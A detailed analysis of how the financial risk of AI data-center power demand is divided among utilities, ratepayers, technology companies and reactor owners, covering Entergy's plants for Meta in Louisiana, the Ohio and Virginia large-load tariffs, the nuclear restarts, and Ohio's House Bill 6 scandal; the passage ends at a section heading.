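Two months after the vote, Meta announced it was selling most of Hyperion. Blue Owl Capital, a fund manager, invested about $3 billion for 80 percent of a joint venture called Beignet Investor, and Meta kept the rest. Beignet borrowed $27 billion to build the campus and now owns Laidley. Meta rents the campus on a series of four-year leases and can leave as early as 2033. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report that the opponents' lawyer, Susan Stevens Miller, submitted to the commission with a *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement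 of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026). Beignet had registered as a company on the day of the commission's vote.

At the end of 2033 the three plants would be four or five years old, and about $2.7 billion of their $3.2 billion cost would still be on Entergy's books. Meta's lease is with Beignet, but Entergy's power contract is with Laidley and still runs to 2041. If Meta moved out, Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charges or the termination fee. Miller's argument that the 15-year term no longer protected anyone, because Meta could leave after four years, therefore overstates the change.

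It is less clear whether Laidley could pay. Neither Laidley nor Beignet has substantial assets apart from the campus, which would be worth less without a tenant, especially during a slump in AI. Meta signed a guaranty as Laidley's parent but is no longer its parent, and Miller argued that Entergy therefore had no enforceable guaranty. Miller may be wrong, because a guaranty usually continues to bind the company that signed it unless its terms say otherwise. The commission could have settled the question by publishing a legal opinion that Entergy said it had. Even if the guaranty is valid, it caps what Meta would pay.

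Blue Owl and the lenders negotiated better protection. If Meta leaves and selling the campus does not fully repay the bondholders and Blue Owl, Meta must pay the difference. This gives Meta a strong reason to stay or find another tenant, which indirectly helps Entergy's customers. But any such payment would go to investors, and it is unclear whether Entergy's claim on Laidley would rank ahead of theirs. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

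### Seven more plants

Meta has meanwhile enlarged the planned campus to 5 gigawatts, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Metapocalypse*, and Entergy has asked to build seven more gas plants, mainly to serve it. The seven would have a combined capacity of 5.2 gigawatts, according to the news site Development Docket (2026). With the original three, they would supply roughly 7.5 gigawatts. Some of the capacity above 5 gigawatts may be for cooling, reserves or other customers.

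The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *PSC sets process in motion to benefit monopoly utilities and Big Tech* puts the cost of the new proposal at over $22 billion. That is about $3 billion per plant, nearly three times the original estimate for each of the first three, so the total probably includes transmission lines and other equipment. Costs have also risen. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that one of the three approved plants is already over its original budget.

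Entergy's argument about replacing future plants would be much harder to make for ten plants than for three. If Meta left, ten plants would give Entergy more than three times as much spare capacity as three would, and Entergy had forecast a need for only four new plants in the early 2040s. A longer contract or a larger termination fee could make up for this.

The commission has again moved quickly. In December 2025 it adopted a fast-track rule, the "Lightning Directive," and in April 2026 it voted four to one to let Entergy's new application proceed without a judge's recommendation. That summer, a commission judge ordered Meta to hand over documents on its investment, the permanent jobs it expected to create and its demand for electricity. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that the commissioners overturned the order in August by three votes to one. The opponents have appealed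 to a state court, according to *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (Arbaje, 2026). Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups appealing.

Hawkins found in *Tracked changes* (2026) that Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory and public affairs, twice wrote or edited commissioners' motions in support of projects by Meta and the carmaker Hyundai.

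Opposition has also spread from consumer groups to landowners. Some say Entergy is threatening to take land by eminent domain for Meta's power lines (Hawkins 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*). In November they joined a lawsuit against the fast-track rule, which the plaintiffs say the commission adopted without telling the public. They have asked a judge to stop the commission's December 16, 2026 vote on the seven plants (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

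Entergy has much more at stake in that vote than in the three plants it is already building. If the whole $22 billion entered its rate base on the same terms as the earlier example, shareholders would earn about $1.1 billion in the first full year, compared with $160 million on the original $3.2 billion. Entergy would lose the chance to earn that return if Meta cancelled the expansion before construction began, and no settlement or termination fee for the first three plants would replace it.

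## How large-load tariffs divide the risk in Ohio and Virginia

Entergy negotiated its protections with Meta in private, for one campus. Many other utilities use a large-load tariff, a rate schedule with published terms for every new customer above a certain size. The terms determine how much a data center owes if it uses less power than it reserved, and therefore how much of the loss from an AI slump or a cap on frontier training would fall on the utility and its other customers.

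The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) compares ways to protect utilities and their customers from stranded costs and concludes that the new tariffs are the most effective available.

### The parts of a tariff

An eligibility threshold determines which customers the terms cover. AEP Ohio, the AEP subsidiary that is Ohio's largest utility, and Dominion Energy Virginia, which serves the country's largest data center market, both set theirs at 25 megawatts, about the average use of 20,000 American homes. Dominion's schedule, called GS-5, also requires a load factor of at least 75 percent, meaning that average use must be at least three quarters of peak use. Most data centers qualify because they run at 80 to 90 percent, but a factory that works one shift a day does not. *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (Lindemann,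 2026) lists higher thresholds at some utilities, such as 75 megawatts at Ameren Missouri and 150 at Indiana Michigan Power. AEP Ohio counts commonly owned facilities at one location together to prevent developers from staying under the threshold by dividing a campus into several small facilities.

A data center takes years to fill with computers, so a ramp-up period lets customers increase their reserved capacity in steps. AEP Ohio's customers must reserve at least half of their final capacity in the first year and 90 percent by the fourth. The length of the contract determines how much of its investment the utility can recover before the customer can leave.

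Large customers pay an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour they use and a demand charge based on the highest rate at which they draw power. Demand charges pay for the plants, lines and substations needed to meet the customer's peak. Under an 85 percent minimum bill, a data center that has reserved 100 megawatts owes demand charges on at least 85 megawatts, even in a month when it draws nothing.

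A minimum bill is worth little if the customer cannot pay it, and some data centers belong to companies with no other assets, such as Laidley in Louisiana. Utilities therefore require collateral at signing, such as cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a richer company. They also charge an exit fee for ending the contract early, because a customer could otherwise escape the minimum bill by cancelling.

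The main terms in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* and the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) compare as follows:

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Contract length | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 |
| Minimum demand charge | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
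| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract; none from the financially strongest customers | $1.5 million per megawatt, reduced by up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | Possible five years after the ramp-up, for 36 months of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges |
| Reducing capacity | Up to 25%, if another customer takes it over | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it over, with three years' notice |

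AEP Ohio's 85 percent minimum applies only to customers of about 117 megawatts or more. For smaller customers, the minimum rises with size, from 60 percent at the threshold to 82.5 percent at 100 megawatts. For eleven months after heavy use, however, a customer must pay for at least 85 percent of its recent peak.

AEP Ohio's exit fee gives a departing customer no discount. A data center with a four-year ramp-up can first leave after year nine of its twelve-year contract, and it must then pay three years of minimum charges, as many years as remain on the contract.

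The two tariffs also protect different investments. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but leaves generation to the market, so its minimum bill covers only wires. Dominion also owns power plants, and its tariff sets a lower minimum for generation than for wires. This makes economic sense because Dominion can use a plant for other customers or sell the power, while a substation beside an empty data center may have no other use. New customers owe the generation minimum even if they buy their power from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to plan for their possible return.

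### How Ohio's queue shrank

AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centers because requests overwhelmed it. Fifty customers wanted a total of 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In October 2024, two coalitions submitted rival settlements to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Data Center Coalition backed one, along with several power suppliers and a manufacturers' energy group. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other. In July 2025, the commission adopted the settlement AEP Ohio backed and told the utility to start connecting data centers again (PUCO, 2025).

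AEP Ohio then asked developers to show that they controlled a site and to pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a connection study. Only 13 gigawatts of requests reached the study stage, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. After the studies, developers had 60 days to sign a service contract and a letter promising to repay all construction costs if they cancelled or delayed by more than a year. By February 2026 they had signed for 5.6 gigawatts.

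More than half of the queue dropped out at a stage that cost at most $100,000 per project. Many of those requests were probably speculative, though some developers may have left because they disliked the contract that came next. Enverus, an energy research firm, estimated that terms like AEP Ohio's could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100-megawatt data center and cut new requests by half, according to Utility Dive.

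The president of Ohio's manufacturers' association objected that AEP had used the 30-gigawatt figure only with the media, never for planning, and had not lowered its forecast (Evans, 2026, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). If that is right, the shorter queue has not yet saved other customers much, because PJM plans transmission lines from the forecasts that utilities submit.

The tariff also exempts most of the load, because data centers had signed for 12.2 gigawatts before it took effect, more than two thirds of AEP Ohio's total of nearly 18 in February 2026. AEP Ohio has warned these data centers that the exemption could end in a pending rate case. *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (Ford, 2026) reports that the commission ordered the company in August 2026 to add further protections for other customers. The tariff's stricter terms did not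 keep large projects away for long. The 10.4-gigawatt Ohio data center that Howland reported in October is nearly twice as large as everything developers had signed for under the tariff by February.

### A customer that stops in year six

Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts from Dominion under GS-5, runs at full capacity for five years, and stops using power at the start of year six. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm E3, puts the average GS-5 demand charge at $244 per kilowatt a year, or $24.4 million a year for 100 megawatts.

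Feng and colleagues do not divide the $244 between generation and wires, so the minimum can only be calculated as a range. The customer would still owe 60 percent of the charge if it were all for generation and 85 percent if it were all for wires, with nine years of the contract remaining.

| | At 60% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Demand charges still paid each year | $14.6 million | $20.7 million |
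| Paid over nine years | $132 million | $187 million |
| Demand charges lost each year | $9.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Lost over nine years | $88 million | $33 million |

The true figures are probably closer to the right-hand column. Dominion's older rate for large customers, GS-4, has an average demand charge of $140, and Feng and colleagues say the increase to $244 comes mainly from wires. If wires account for all of the extra $104, the customer would pay at least $17.2 million a year, and the gap would be at most about $7 million.

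The customer's full bill would have been about $62 million a year, including energy charges and riders, which are surcharges for particular costs. Much of the difference is fuel and purchased power that Dominion would no longer need. But riders also recover the cost of some power plants, so Dominion could lose more than the table shows. If no new customer took over the capacity, the commission could raise other customers' rates at one of its biennial reviews to fill the gap. In northern Virginia, another data center would probably want the connection unless the whole industry was shrinking.

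A customer could lower its payments somewhat by keeping the contract and giving notice that it wanted to reserve less capacity. Three years after the notice, its reserved capacity would fall to 80 megawatts at no cost. A customer that gave notice at the start of year six would save $18 million to $25 million by the end of the contract.

If the customer cancelled outright, it would owe an exit fee equal to its remaining minimum charges. The commission has not decided how Dominion must treat exit fees when it sets rates, so it is unclear how quickly the money would lower other customers' bills.

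Bankruptcy would be more serious. The customer would have posted $150 million in collateral at signing, but Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year, so $96 million would remain after five years. That would cover between half and three quarters of what the customer owed. A company with excellent credit might have posted only $45 million, of which $29 million would be left. Such a company is less likely to fail, but a credit rating from the start of an AI boom is weak evidence of its finances six years later.

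After year fourteen, the customer owes nothing more unless it keeps taking service. At that point, as in Louisiana, more than half the cost of a new plant with a thirty-year recovery period would still be unpaid.

AEP Ohio could collect minimum charges from a similar customer for seven more years, through year twelve. It holds customers to these charges "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service." If a treaty forced a customer to switch off its chips, the customer's lawyers might argue that the clause did not apply because the customer had not chosen to do so.

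A minimum bill also gives a data center's owner a reason to keep the computers running. The Virginia customer owes $15 million to $21 million a year even if it is idle, so running at full capacity would cost only another $41 million to $48 million. If a cap stopped its research, the owner would have more reason to use the chips for inference than if turning them off saved the full $62 million.

### Customers who never arrive

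E3's *Beyond the Headlines*, published in June 2026, also simulates a worse case, in which Dominion builds for a 100-megawatt data center that never uses any power. In that simulation, the protections in GS-5 reduce the net cost of such a customer by about 86 percent compared with the previous tariff. In the base case, where the data center operates as planned, it pays $37 million more than it costs to serve. Under other assumptions, the result ranges from a gain of $166 million to a loss of $92 million.

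E3's announcement and one-page summary of its GS-5 study do not name a sponsor. The summary's file name includes "CloudHQ," the name of a data center developer that took part in the Virginia rate case, which suggests but does not prove that CloudHQ paid for the study. Amazon commissioned E3's earlier study of Amazon's own data centers, according to Power Magazine's *Amazon Data Centers Aren’t Raising Your Electric Bills*. E3 did publish the model behind the GS-5 study, so critics can change its assumptions.

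An important assumption in the base case is that Dominion buys 60 percent of the customer's power on the market and builds only part of the supply. A utility that built gas plants for the whole load, as Entergy is doing, would have much more to lose if the customer never came.

The effect on bills is small partly because these figures cover a single data center. The $37 million gain is worth less than 3 cents a month to a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and the $92 million loss would cost it about 7 cents. If costs simply added up, a hundred data centers with the worst result would cost the household nearly $7 a month.

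A tariff protects a utility only against customers who have signed. Four other AEP utilities, in a region that includes Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, had more generating capacity than they needed. In late 2025 they asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission to sell up to 750 megawatts of it in a PJM auction, above the usual limit. According to Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor and a group of rival power producers said the utilities had apparently acquired the capacity for data centers that never materialized. The monitor objected that the utilities' customers had guaranteed the cost of this capacity, which would compete with plants whose investors had taken the risk themselves.

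FERC rejected the request in February 2026 and blamed the surplus on AEP's "own business decisions," according to Utility Dive. AEP had argued that selling the capacity would reduce its customers' fuel charges, so the customers lost that saving. Indiana Michigan Power, one of the four, has a large-load tariff. The tariff did not prevent the surplus, but it is unclear whether any of the missing data centers had signed under it.

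Virginia's commission addressed this danger separately. Dominion wanted to base its 2026 and 2027 rates on its full forecast of spending for data centers. The commission allowed only the spending tied to signed service contracts and to signed or pending construction letters. Dominion can recover more later if the other projects go ahead.

### Whether other customers pay more

Most of the studies that find data centers don't raise rates rely, like E3's, on the argument that data centers help pay the grid's fixed costs. EPRI, a research group owned by utilities, found that data center growth was associated with retail rates averaging 6 percent lower between 2019 and 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?*. EPRI also credits the lower rates to new power plants, which tend to be cheaper than the ones they replace. E3 points out that Dominion's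 rates were 16 percent below the national average while it served a quarter of the country's data center load.

These are weak grounds for reassuring households. Dominion's rates could be low for other reasons, and the average rate across all customers can fall simply because large customers, who pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, buy a larger share of the electricity. Beer and colleagues also cite a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in a group of counties after their first data center arrived. They note that Berkeley Lab's findings, otherwise similar to their own, did not hold in the PJM region, which includes Ohio and most of Virginia.

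Dominion's own accounts are stronger evidence that data centers were paying too little. The company calculated the return it earned in 2024 on the plant and wires serving each group of customers. It earned 6.28 percent on customers that will move to GS-5 and 20.75 percent on the large customers that will remain on GS-4. For transmission lines alone, the figures were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. Only outdoor lighting earned Dominion a lower return than the future GS-5 group.

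Those returns depend on how Dominion divides shared costs among its customers. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* reported that consumer advocates say Dominion's method favors data centers because they use power steadily. If the advocates are right, the true return from data centers was even lower. The commission has told Dominion to develop alternatives for its next rate review.

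Households also pay through the PJM capacity market, even if every data center pays its own utility in full. The market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion to data centers that did not yet exist, according to Utility Dive.

Martin and Peskoe, of Harvard Law School, argue that utilities offer data centers attractive rates at the public's expense by exploiting the usual practice of spreading expansion costs over all customers. Technology companies have promised to pay their fair share, but Kury (2026) points out in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* that there is no agreed way to calculate that share and that the full effect on rates may take years to appear.

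The claim that data centers raised household rates before 2025 is poorly supported for the country as a whole but fairly convincing in PJM, where data centers have pushed up capacity prices.

### Where the tariffs fall short

Twenty-five utilities in 19 states have approved tariffs specifically for data centers, 18 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to E3's *An Empirical Analysis of Data Center Grid Utilization, Cost-of-Service and Revenue Contributions* (2026). The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026) uses a broader count that includes service rules and tariffs for any kind of large customer. By the end of March 2026, there were 77 of these at 60 utilities, 51 approved and 26 proposed.

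The terms vary widely. Of the five rates that Feng and colleagues compared, only GS-5 had a minimum demand requirement; the others included rates at Georgia Power, ComEd in Illinois and Oncor in Texas. Utilities can still negotiate such terms with individual customers. Regulatory staff in Pennsylvania proposed a model tariff with an 80 percent minimum but contracts of only five years. In Maryland, a 2025 bill would have required contracts lasting twenty years after the ramp-up, a 90 percent minimum and an exit fee equal to ten years of minimum charges. Such contracts would have covered most of the time utilities need to pay off a plant, but the bill died in committee.

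GS-5 also covers existing customers only in part, which is a large gap because Virginia already has so many data centers. Its fourteen-year contracts and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign in 2027 or later. Customers that Dominion served before 2016 are also exempt from its minimum demand charges. Other existing customers could reduce their reserved capacity once, without penalty, before the new terms began.

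The GS-5 minimum bill also excludes what Dominion pays for capacity in PJM's auctions, so it does not recover that cost if a data center stops using power after Dominion has bought capacity for it. Virginia's Senate Bill 253 would direct Dominion to propose charging GS-5 customers for its net cost of capacity from the auctions, starting in January 2027, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026).

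Transmission costs are still in dispute. In July 2026 the Virginia commission changed how it divides these costs, which lowers households' share by up to 2.84 percent, according to Utility Dive. It also ordered Dominion to draft a rule that would make large customers pay upfront for certain lines. Amazon opposed mandatory payments, while Google supported letting large customers pay voluntarily, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. The commission has not decided who will pay for upgrades deeper in the grid that are needed because several data centers have connected.

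## Nuclear restarts and new reactors backed by technology companies

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have made agreements directly with the owners and developers of nuclear reactors. Some of these agreements are bringing closed reactors back into service, while others are for reactors that have not been built yet.

### Three reactors coming out of retirement

Constellation, which runs the country's largest nuclear fleet, is restarting the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2. NextEra Energy is restarting Duane Arnold, Iowa's only nuclear plant. Holtec International took over the Palisades plant in Michigan to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it.

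| | Crane | Duane Arnold | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Capacity | 835 megawatts | 615 megawatts | 805 megawatts |
| Buyer | Microsoft | Google, with a local cooperative taking the rest | Two rural electric cooperatives |
| Contract | 20 years | 25 years | Long-term |
| Federal loan | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion | Up to $1.52 billion |
| Cost of restart | About $1.6 billion | Undisclosed, probably at least $2.4 billion | Probably at least $1.9 billion |
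| Status in late 2026 | Restart planned for 2027, federal approvals pending | Restart planned for late 2028 or early 2029, federal approval pending | Fuel loaded, reactor not yet started |

Dalrymple, an editor at the magazine New Energy World, gives the lengths of Microsoft's and Google's contracts. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE issues $1.9 billion loan for NextEra’s Duane Arnold restart* (2026) compares the three loans and calls Duane Arnold's the largest yet for a restart.

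The cost of Crane comes from *The Reactivation*, an online essay, and Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* also attributes about $1.6 billion of work to a restart. Lehmann and colleagues reported that NextEra's executives declined to discuss the cost of reopening Duane Arnold, but it can be estimated from the project's $1.9 billion loan. The loan comes from the Title 17 program, according to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page. Title 17 loans can cover at most 80 percent of a project's cost, which implies a budget of about $2.4 billion or more. The estimate for Palisades uses the same rule.

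A nuclear plant can restart without a technology company's backing, as Palisades shows. The buyers of its power, Wolverine Power Cooperative and Hoosier Energy, supply rural homes and businesses in Michigan, Indiana and Illinois. Those customers would still need electricity if AI demand collapsed, although the market price might then fall below what the cooperatives had agreed to pay.

Palisades is also the closest to running. By November 30, 2026, Holtec had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, and start the chain reaction. It had planned to restart in late 2025, but inspectors found thousands of cracked tubes in the steam generators. In September 2026, a fuel assembly tipped over during loading,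 and engineers needed a purpose-built machine to retrieve it. According to Combs's *Damaged nuclear fuel assembly retrieved but criticism of Palisades restart plan escalates* (2026), the federal regulator had also warned Holtec about a "chilled work environment," its term for a workplace where people hesitate to raise safety concerns.

Constellation says Crane is ahead of schedule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, finished its environmental review in September 2026 but had not yet approved an exemption and three license changes the restart needs, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold received its state certificate in June, and its federal review continues.

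Microsoft's contract for power from Crane would last until about 2047 and Google's for power from Duane Arnold until about 2054, but both reactors' old licenses would have expired in 2034. The owners will have to win license extensions before they can collect most of the promised money.

Together the three reactors would supply 2,255 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity of the three gas plants that Entergy is building for Meta. Few other closed reactors could be restarted. "You can count on one hand the number of sites," Steve Comello of the EFI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports low-carbon energy, told Connecticut Public (2025). To get much more nuclear power, technology companies must pay for upgrades at working plants, as Google has agreed to do with Constellation, or wait for new reactors.

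### Firm purchases and options on new reactors

Announcements about new reactors mix power purchase agreements with weaker promises. An option allows the buyer to purchase but doesn't require it. A letter of intent records a plan that either side can usually drop at little cost.

| Agreement | Firmest part | Optional or planned part | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | Purchase agreement for up to 50 megawatts from one plant in Tennessee | Up to 500 megawatts in all by 2035 | Construction permit for the Tennessee plant |
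| Amazon and X-energy | Amazon's investment in X-energy and funding for early work in Washington state | Right to buy 320 megawatts, with room for 960 at the site | X-energy's 2026 permit is for another customer's site |
| Meta and TerraPower | Funding to develop two units, 690 megawatts in all | Rights to power from up to six more | TerraPower's 2026 permit is for another customer's site |
| Meta and Oklo | Advance payments toward a plant in southern Ohio | Growth to 1,200 megawatts | None when Meta signed |

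Google's purchase is the firmest of these, but the plant, Hermes 2, would supply less than a tenth of the power that Crane will. Google made the agreement with Kairos and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, according to World Nuclear News' *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration*. The utility buys the electricity, and Google gets the credit for its being carbon-free. Kairos must still obtain an operating license.

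Amazon owns shares in X-energy, so it could gain from the company's success even if it never bought any power. On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for an X-energy plant that will supply electricity and heat to a Dow chemical complex in Texas. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026) describes the permit as the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly sixty years. The permit should help Amazon because X-energy plans to use the same design in Washington, but that site needs its own permit.

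TechSpot reported in January 2026 that Meta had secured more than 6 gigawatts of nuclear power. More than a third of that comes from plants that are already running, and most of the rest depends on options and later phases. The reactors that Meta is helping to fund will not run before the 2030s. TerraPower's first plant, in Wyoming, will serve the utility PacifiCorp. Oklo is less far along. The NRC rejected its first application in 2022 because the company had supplied too little safety information.

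All four developers also need a fuel that is hard to get. Their designs use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which is higher than in ordinary reactor fuel. American companies produce it only in small quantities, and Russia was long the only commercial supplier. The reactors being restarted don't have this problem because they use ordinary fuel.

### Who loses if the buyer needs less power

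Microsoft's price for power from the Crane reactor is confidential. Canary Media reported that Microsoft had pledged $16 billion. If Crane runs at 90 percent of capacity, it would produce about 6.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and $16 billion over twenty years would come to about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a study commissioned by Pennsylvania's construction unions gave the same $16 billion as the restart's contribution to the state's economy, so Canary Media may have mistaken that estimate for Microsoft's pledge.

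At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Microsoft would owe Constellation about $660 million a year. The usual contract requires the buyer to pay for everything the plant produces, even if the buyer's data centers don't need it. If Microsoft resold the power at a market price of 5 cents, it would lose about $330 million a year. Constellation would lose nothing unless Microsoft went bankrupt or negotiated a way out.

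Duane Arnold's previous main customer, the Iowa utility Alliant Energy, did negotiate a way out of its contract. In 2018 it paid NextEra $110 million to end the contract five years early because it did not like NextEra's prices for an extension, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*. The plant could have produced about 24 billion kilowatt-hours over those five years. Even if Alliant was entitled to only two thirds of that, it paid less than 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour it gave up. NextEra scheduled the plant to close in October 2020, but a windstorm that August damaged the cooling towers and ended operation two months early. The exit payment did not compensate workers for the closure, which eliminated hundreds of local jobs, as a City University of New York journalism site reported (CUNY, 2025).

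An existing reactor that loses its buyer has some protection from a federal tax credit that Congress created in 2022. It pays the full amount only to plants that meet wage rules, and it shrinks as the plant's income rises. Before adjustment for inflation, the credit per kilowatt-hour is:

Credit = 1.5 cents − 80% × (income per kilowatt-hour − 2.5 cents)

The credit ranges from zero to 1.5 cents. A plant that earns 5 cents gets no credit. If its income falls to 3 cents, it gets a credit of 1.1 cents, so the government absorbs more than half of the drop. Below 2.5 cents the credit stops growing, and the owner bears any further loss. The credit is therefore only a partial price floor, and it expires after 2032. A reactor with a generous contract gets no credit while the contract lasts.

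NextEra seems to be counting on a different credit for Duane Arnold. According to Lehmann and colleagues, it expects a 10 percent bonus for building in an "energy community," an area that has depended on the energy industry. That bonus is part of the credit for new clean power plants, which lasts ten years and does not shrink when the plant earns more. With the bonus, the credit would be about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $160 million a year. NextEra expects the plant to add up to 16 cents to annual earnings per share, or about $330 million. Taxpayers could therefore provide about half of the expected profit, and would continue to do so if Google's need for power fell.

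An owner faces more financial risk while it is still repairing a reactor. NextEra Energy (2025) says Google will buy power "once operational," so Google's payments cannot cover the plant's costs before then. If the NRC refuses permission or repairs take years longer than planned, the owner has spent the money, has no power to sell, and must still repay the federal loan. Constellation could probably repay its loan with income from its other reactors. Holtec has no comparable fleet, so the government is probably taking more risk at Palisades.

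A fall in AI demand during the repairs at Crane would not by itself give Constellation a reason to stop. If it still had $500 million to spend, finishing the work would entitle it to about $660 million a year from Microsoft, before operating costs. Microsoft might want to end the contract, and might be able to if the contract sets a deadline and Constellation misses it.

If a technology company backs out before a reactor is built, the developer loses the most. The technology company can let an option expire and lose only what it has already paid for engineering, permits or shares, while the developer may be left with a design and a staff but no customer. A utility or another technology company could replace the first customer, but probably not during a slump that affected the whole AI industry. A halt to new data centers would hurt reactor developers for the same reason, even if the contracts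 for all operating reactors stayed in place.

### Jobs, taxes and unions

Duane Arnold will employ more than 450 people permanently, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026). Nearly 1,500 will work on the restart. The department expects more than 600 jobs at Crane. Data centers usually employ far fewer people once construction ends. Reactor jobs also last for decades. Charlie McClintock, a state senator from the area around Duane Arnold, spoke of children who watched their parents work at the plant and later worked there.

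The expected tax payments are less impressive. NextEra Energy expects Duane Arnold to pay local governments an average of $3 million a year. The company's page on the plant puts the lifetime total at more than $75 million, of which the local school district would get upwards of $41 million. These figures come from a study NextEra published, so they may be too high and are unlikely to be too low.

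Construction unions support restarts because they provide long, skilled work. Both political parties have helped pay for them. The Department of Energy credits the Trump administration with financing all three restarts, but the department made the Palisades loan in September 2024, under President Biden. Republican officials in Iowa and Democratic governors in Michigan and Pennsylvania have supported the plants in their states.

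The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear opposes the Duane Arnold restart. Its lawyer, Wally Taylor, argued that Iowa law requires a new plant to provide affordable power to Iowans and that Duane Arnold would supply "just" Google. That is an exaggeration, since Central Iowa Power Cooperative will buy part of the output on the same terms. NextEra Energy says other Iowans will bear none of the cost of the power Google buys. The federal government says the restart will lower electricity costs, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* that the government has not explained how.

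Workers and school districts need the reactor to stay open, but it makes little difference to them who buys the electricity. If a technology company stopped buying its power and the market price was too low to keep the plant running, they could ask the state for a subsidy instead of defending AI. Ohio's reactor owner asked for one in the late 2010s, before data centers were competing for nuclear power.

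### Ohio's nuclear subsidy and the FirstEnergy case

A subsidiary of FirstEnergy, a utility group based in Akron, owned two reactors on Lake Erie, Davis-Besse and Perry. After cheap gas pushed down power prices, the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and announced it would close both plants unless the government helped. Unions and officials from the host communities campaigned openly to save the plants.

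FirstEnergy also secretly paid for influence. From 2017 on, it and its subsidiary sent about $60 million to Generation Now, a nonprofit controlled by the Republican politician Larry Householder. Householder used the money to elect allies to the Ohio House of Representatives, and they made him speaker in January 2019. That July, the legislature passed House Bill 6. It put a charge on every customer's electricity bill to raise $150 million a year for the two reactors from 2021 through 2027, or about $1 billion in all. When opponents tried to put the law to a statewide vote, Generation Now helped pay for a campaign to stop them from collecting enough signatures.

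The law also helped other companies. It let a group of utilities that included AEP charge customers for losses at two 1950s coal plants, one of them in Indiana. It cut the state's requirements for renewable energy and ended those for energy efficiency. It also protected FirstEnergy's local utilities from falling revenue by letting them collect as much as they had in 2018, a good year for them.

Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. In 2023, a jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison. FirstEnergy had by then admitted its part and paid a $230 million penalty under an agreement with federal prosecutors. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to the lawyer Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chairman of PUCO, the commission that regulated its rates. Randazzo denied wrongdoing and died before trial.

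FirstEnergy spent $60 million on bribes and obtained a subsidy worth about seventeen times as much, along with protection for its utilities' revenue. The bribes gave the bill a speaker who was determined to pass it, but they cannot explain every vote, because legislators also heard sincere pleas from people whose jobs depended on the reactors.

The scandal undid much of the law, but slowly and unevenly. A judge blocked the nuclear charge in December 2020, just before customers were due to start paying it. In March 2021 the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy and FirstEnergy's revenue guarantee. Davis-Besse and Perry stayed open anyway, and Meta has since agreed to buy power from both. The coal subsidy drew less public attention, and several utilities supported it. Ohio customers kept paying it until the legislature ended it in 2025, five years after Householder's arrest.

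## Independent power producers and who bears the demand risk

Vistra now owns Davis-Besse and Perry, the two reactors that House Bill 6 promised to subsidize. Like Constellation and Talen Energy, Vistra is an independent power producer. Data centers have raised these companies' earnings from both long-term contracts and sales at market prices.

### Talen's sale to Amazon

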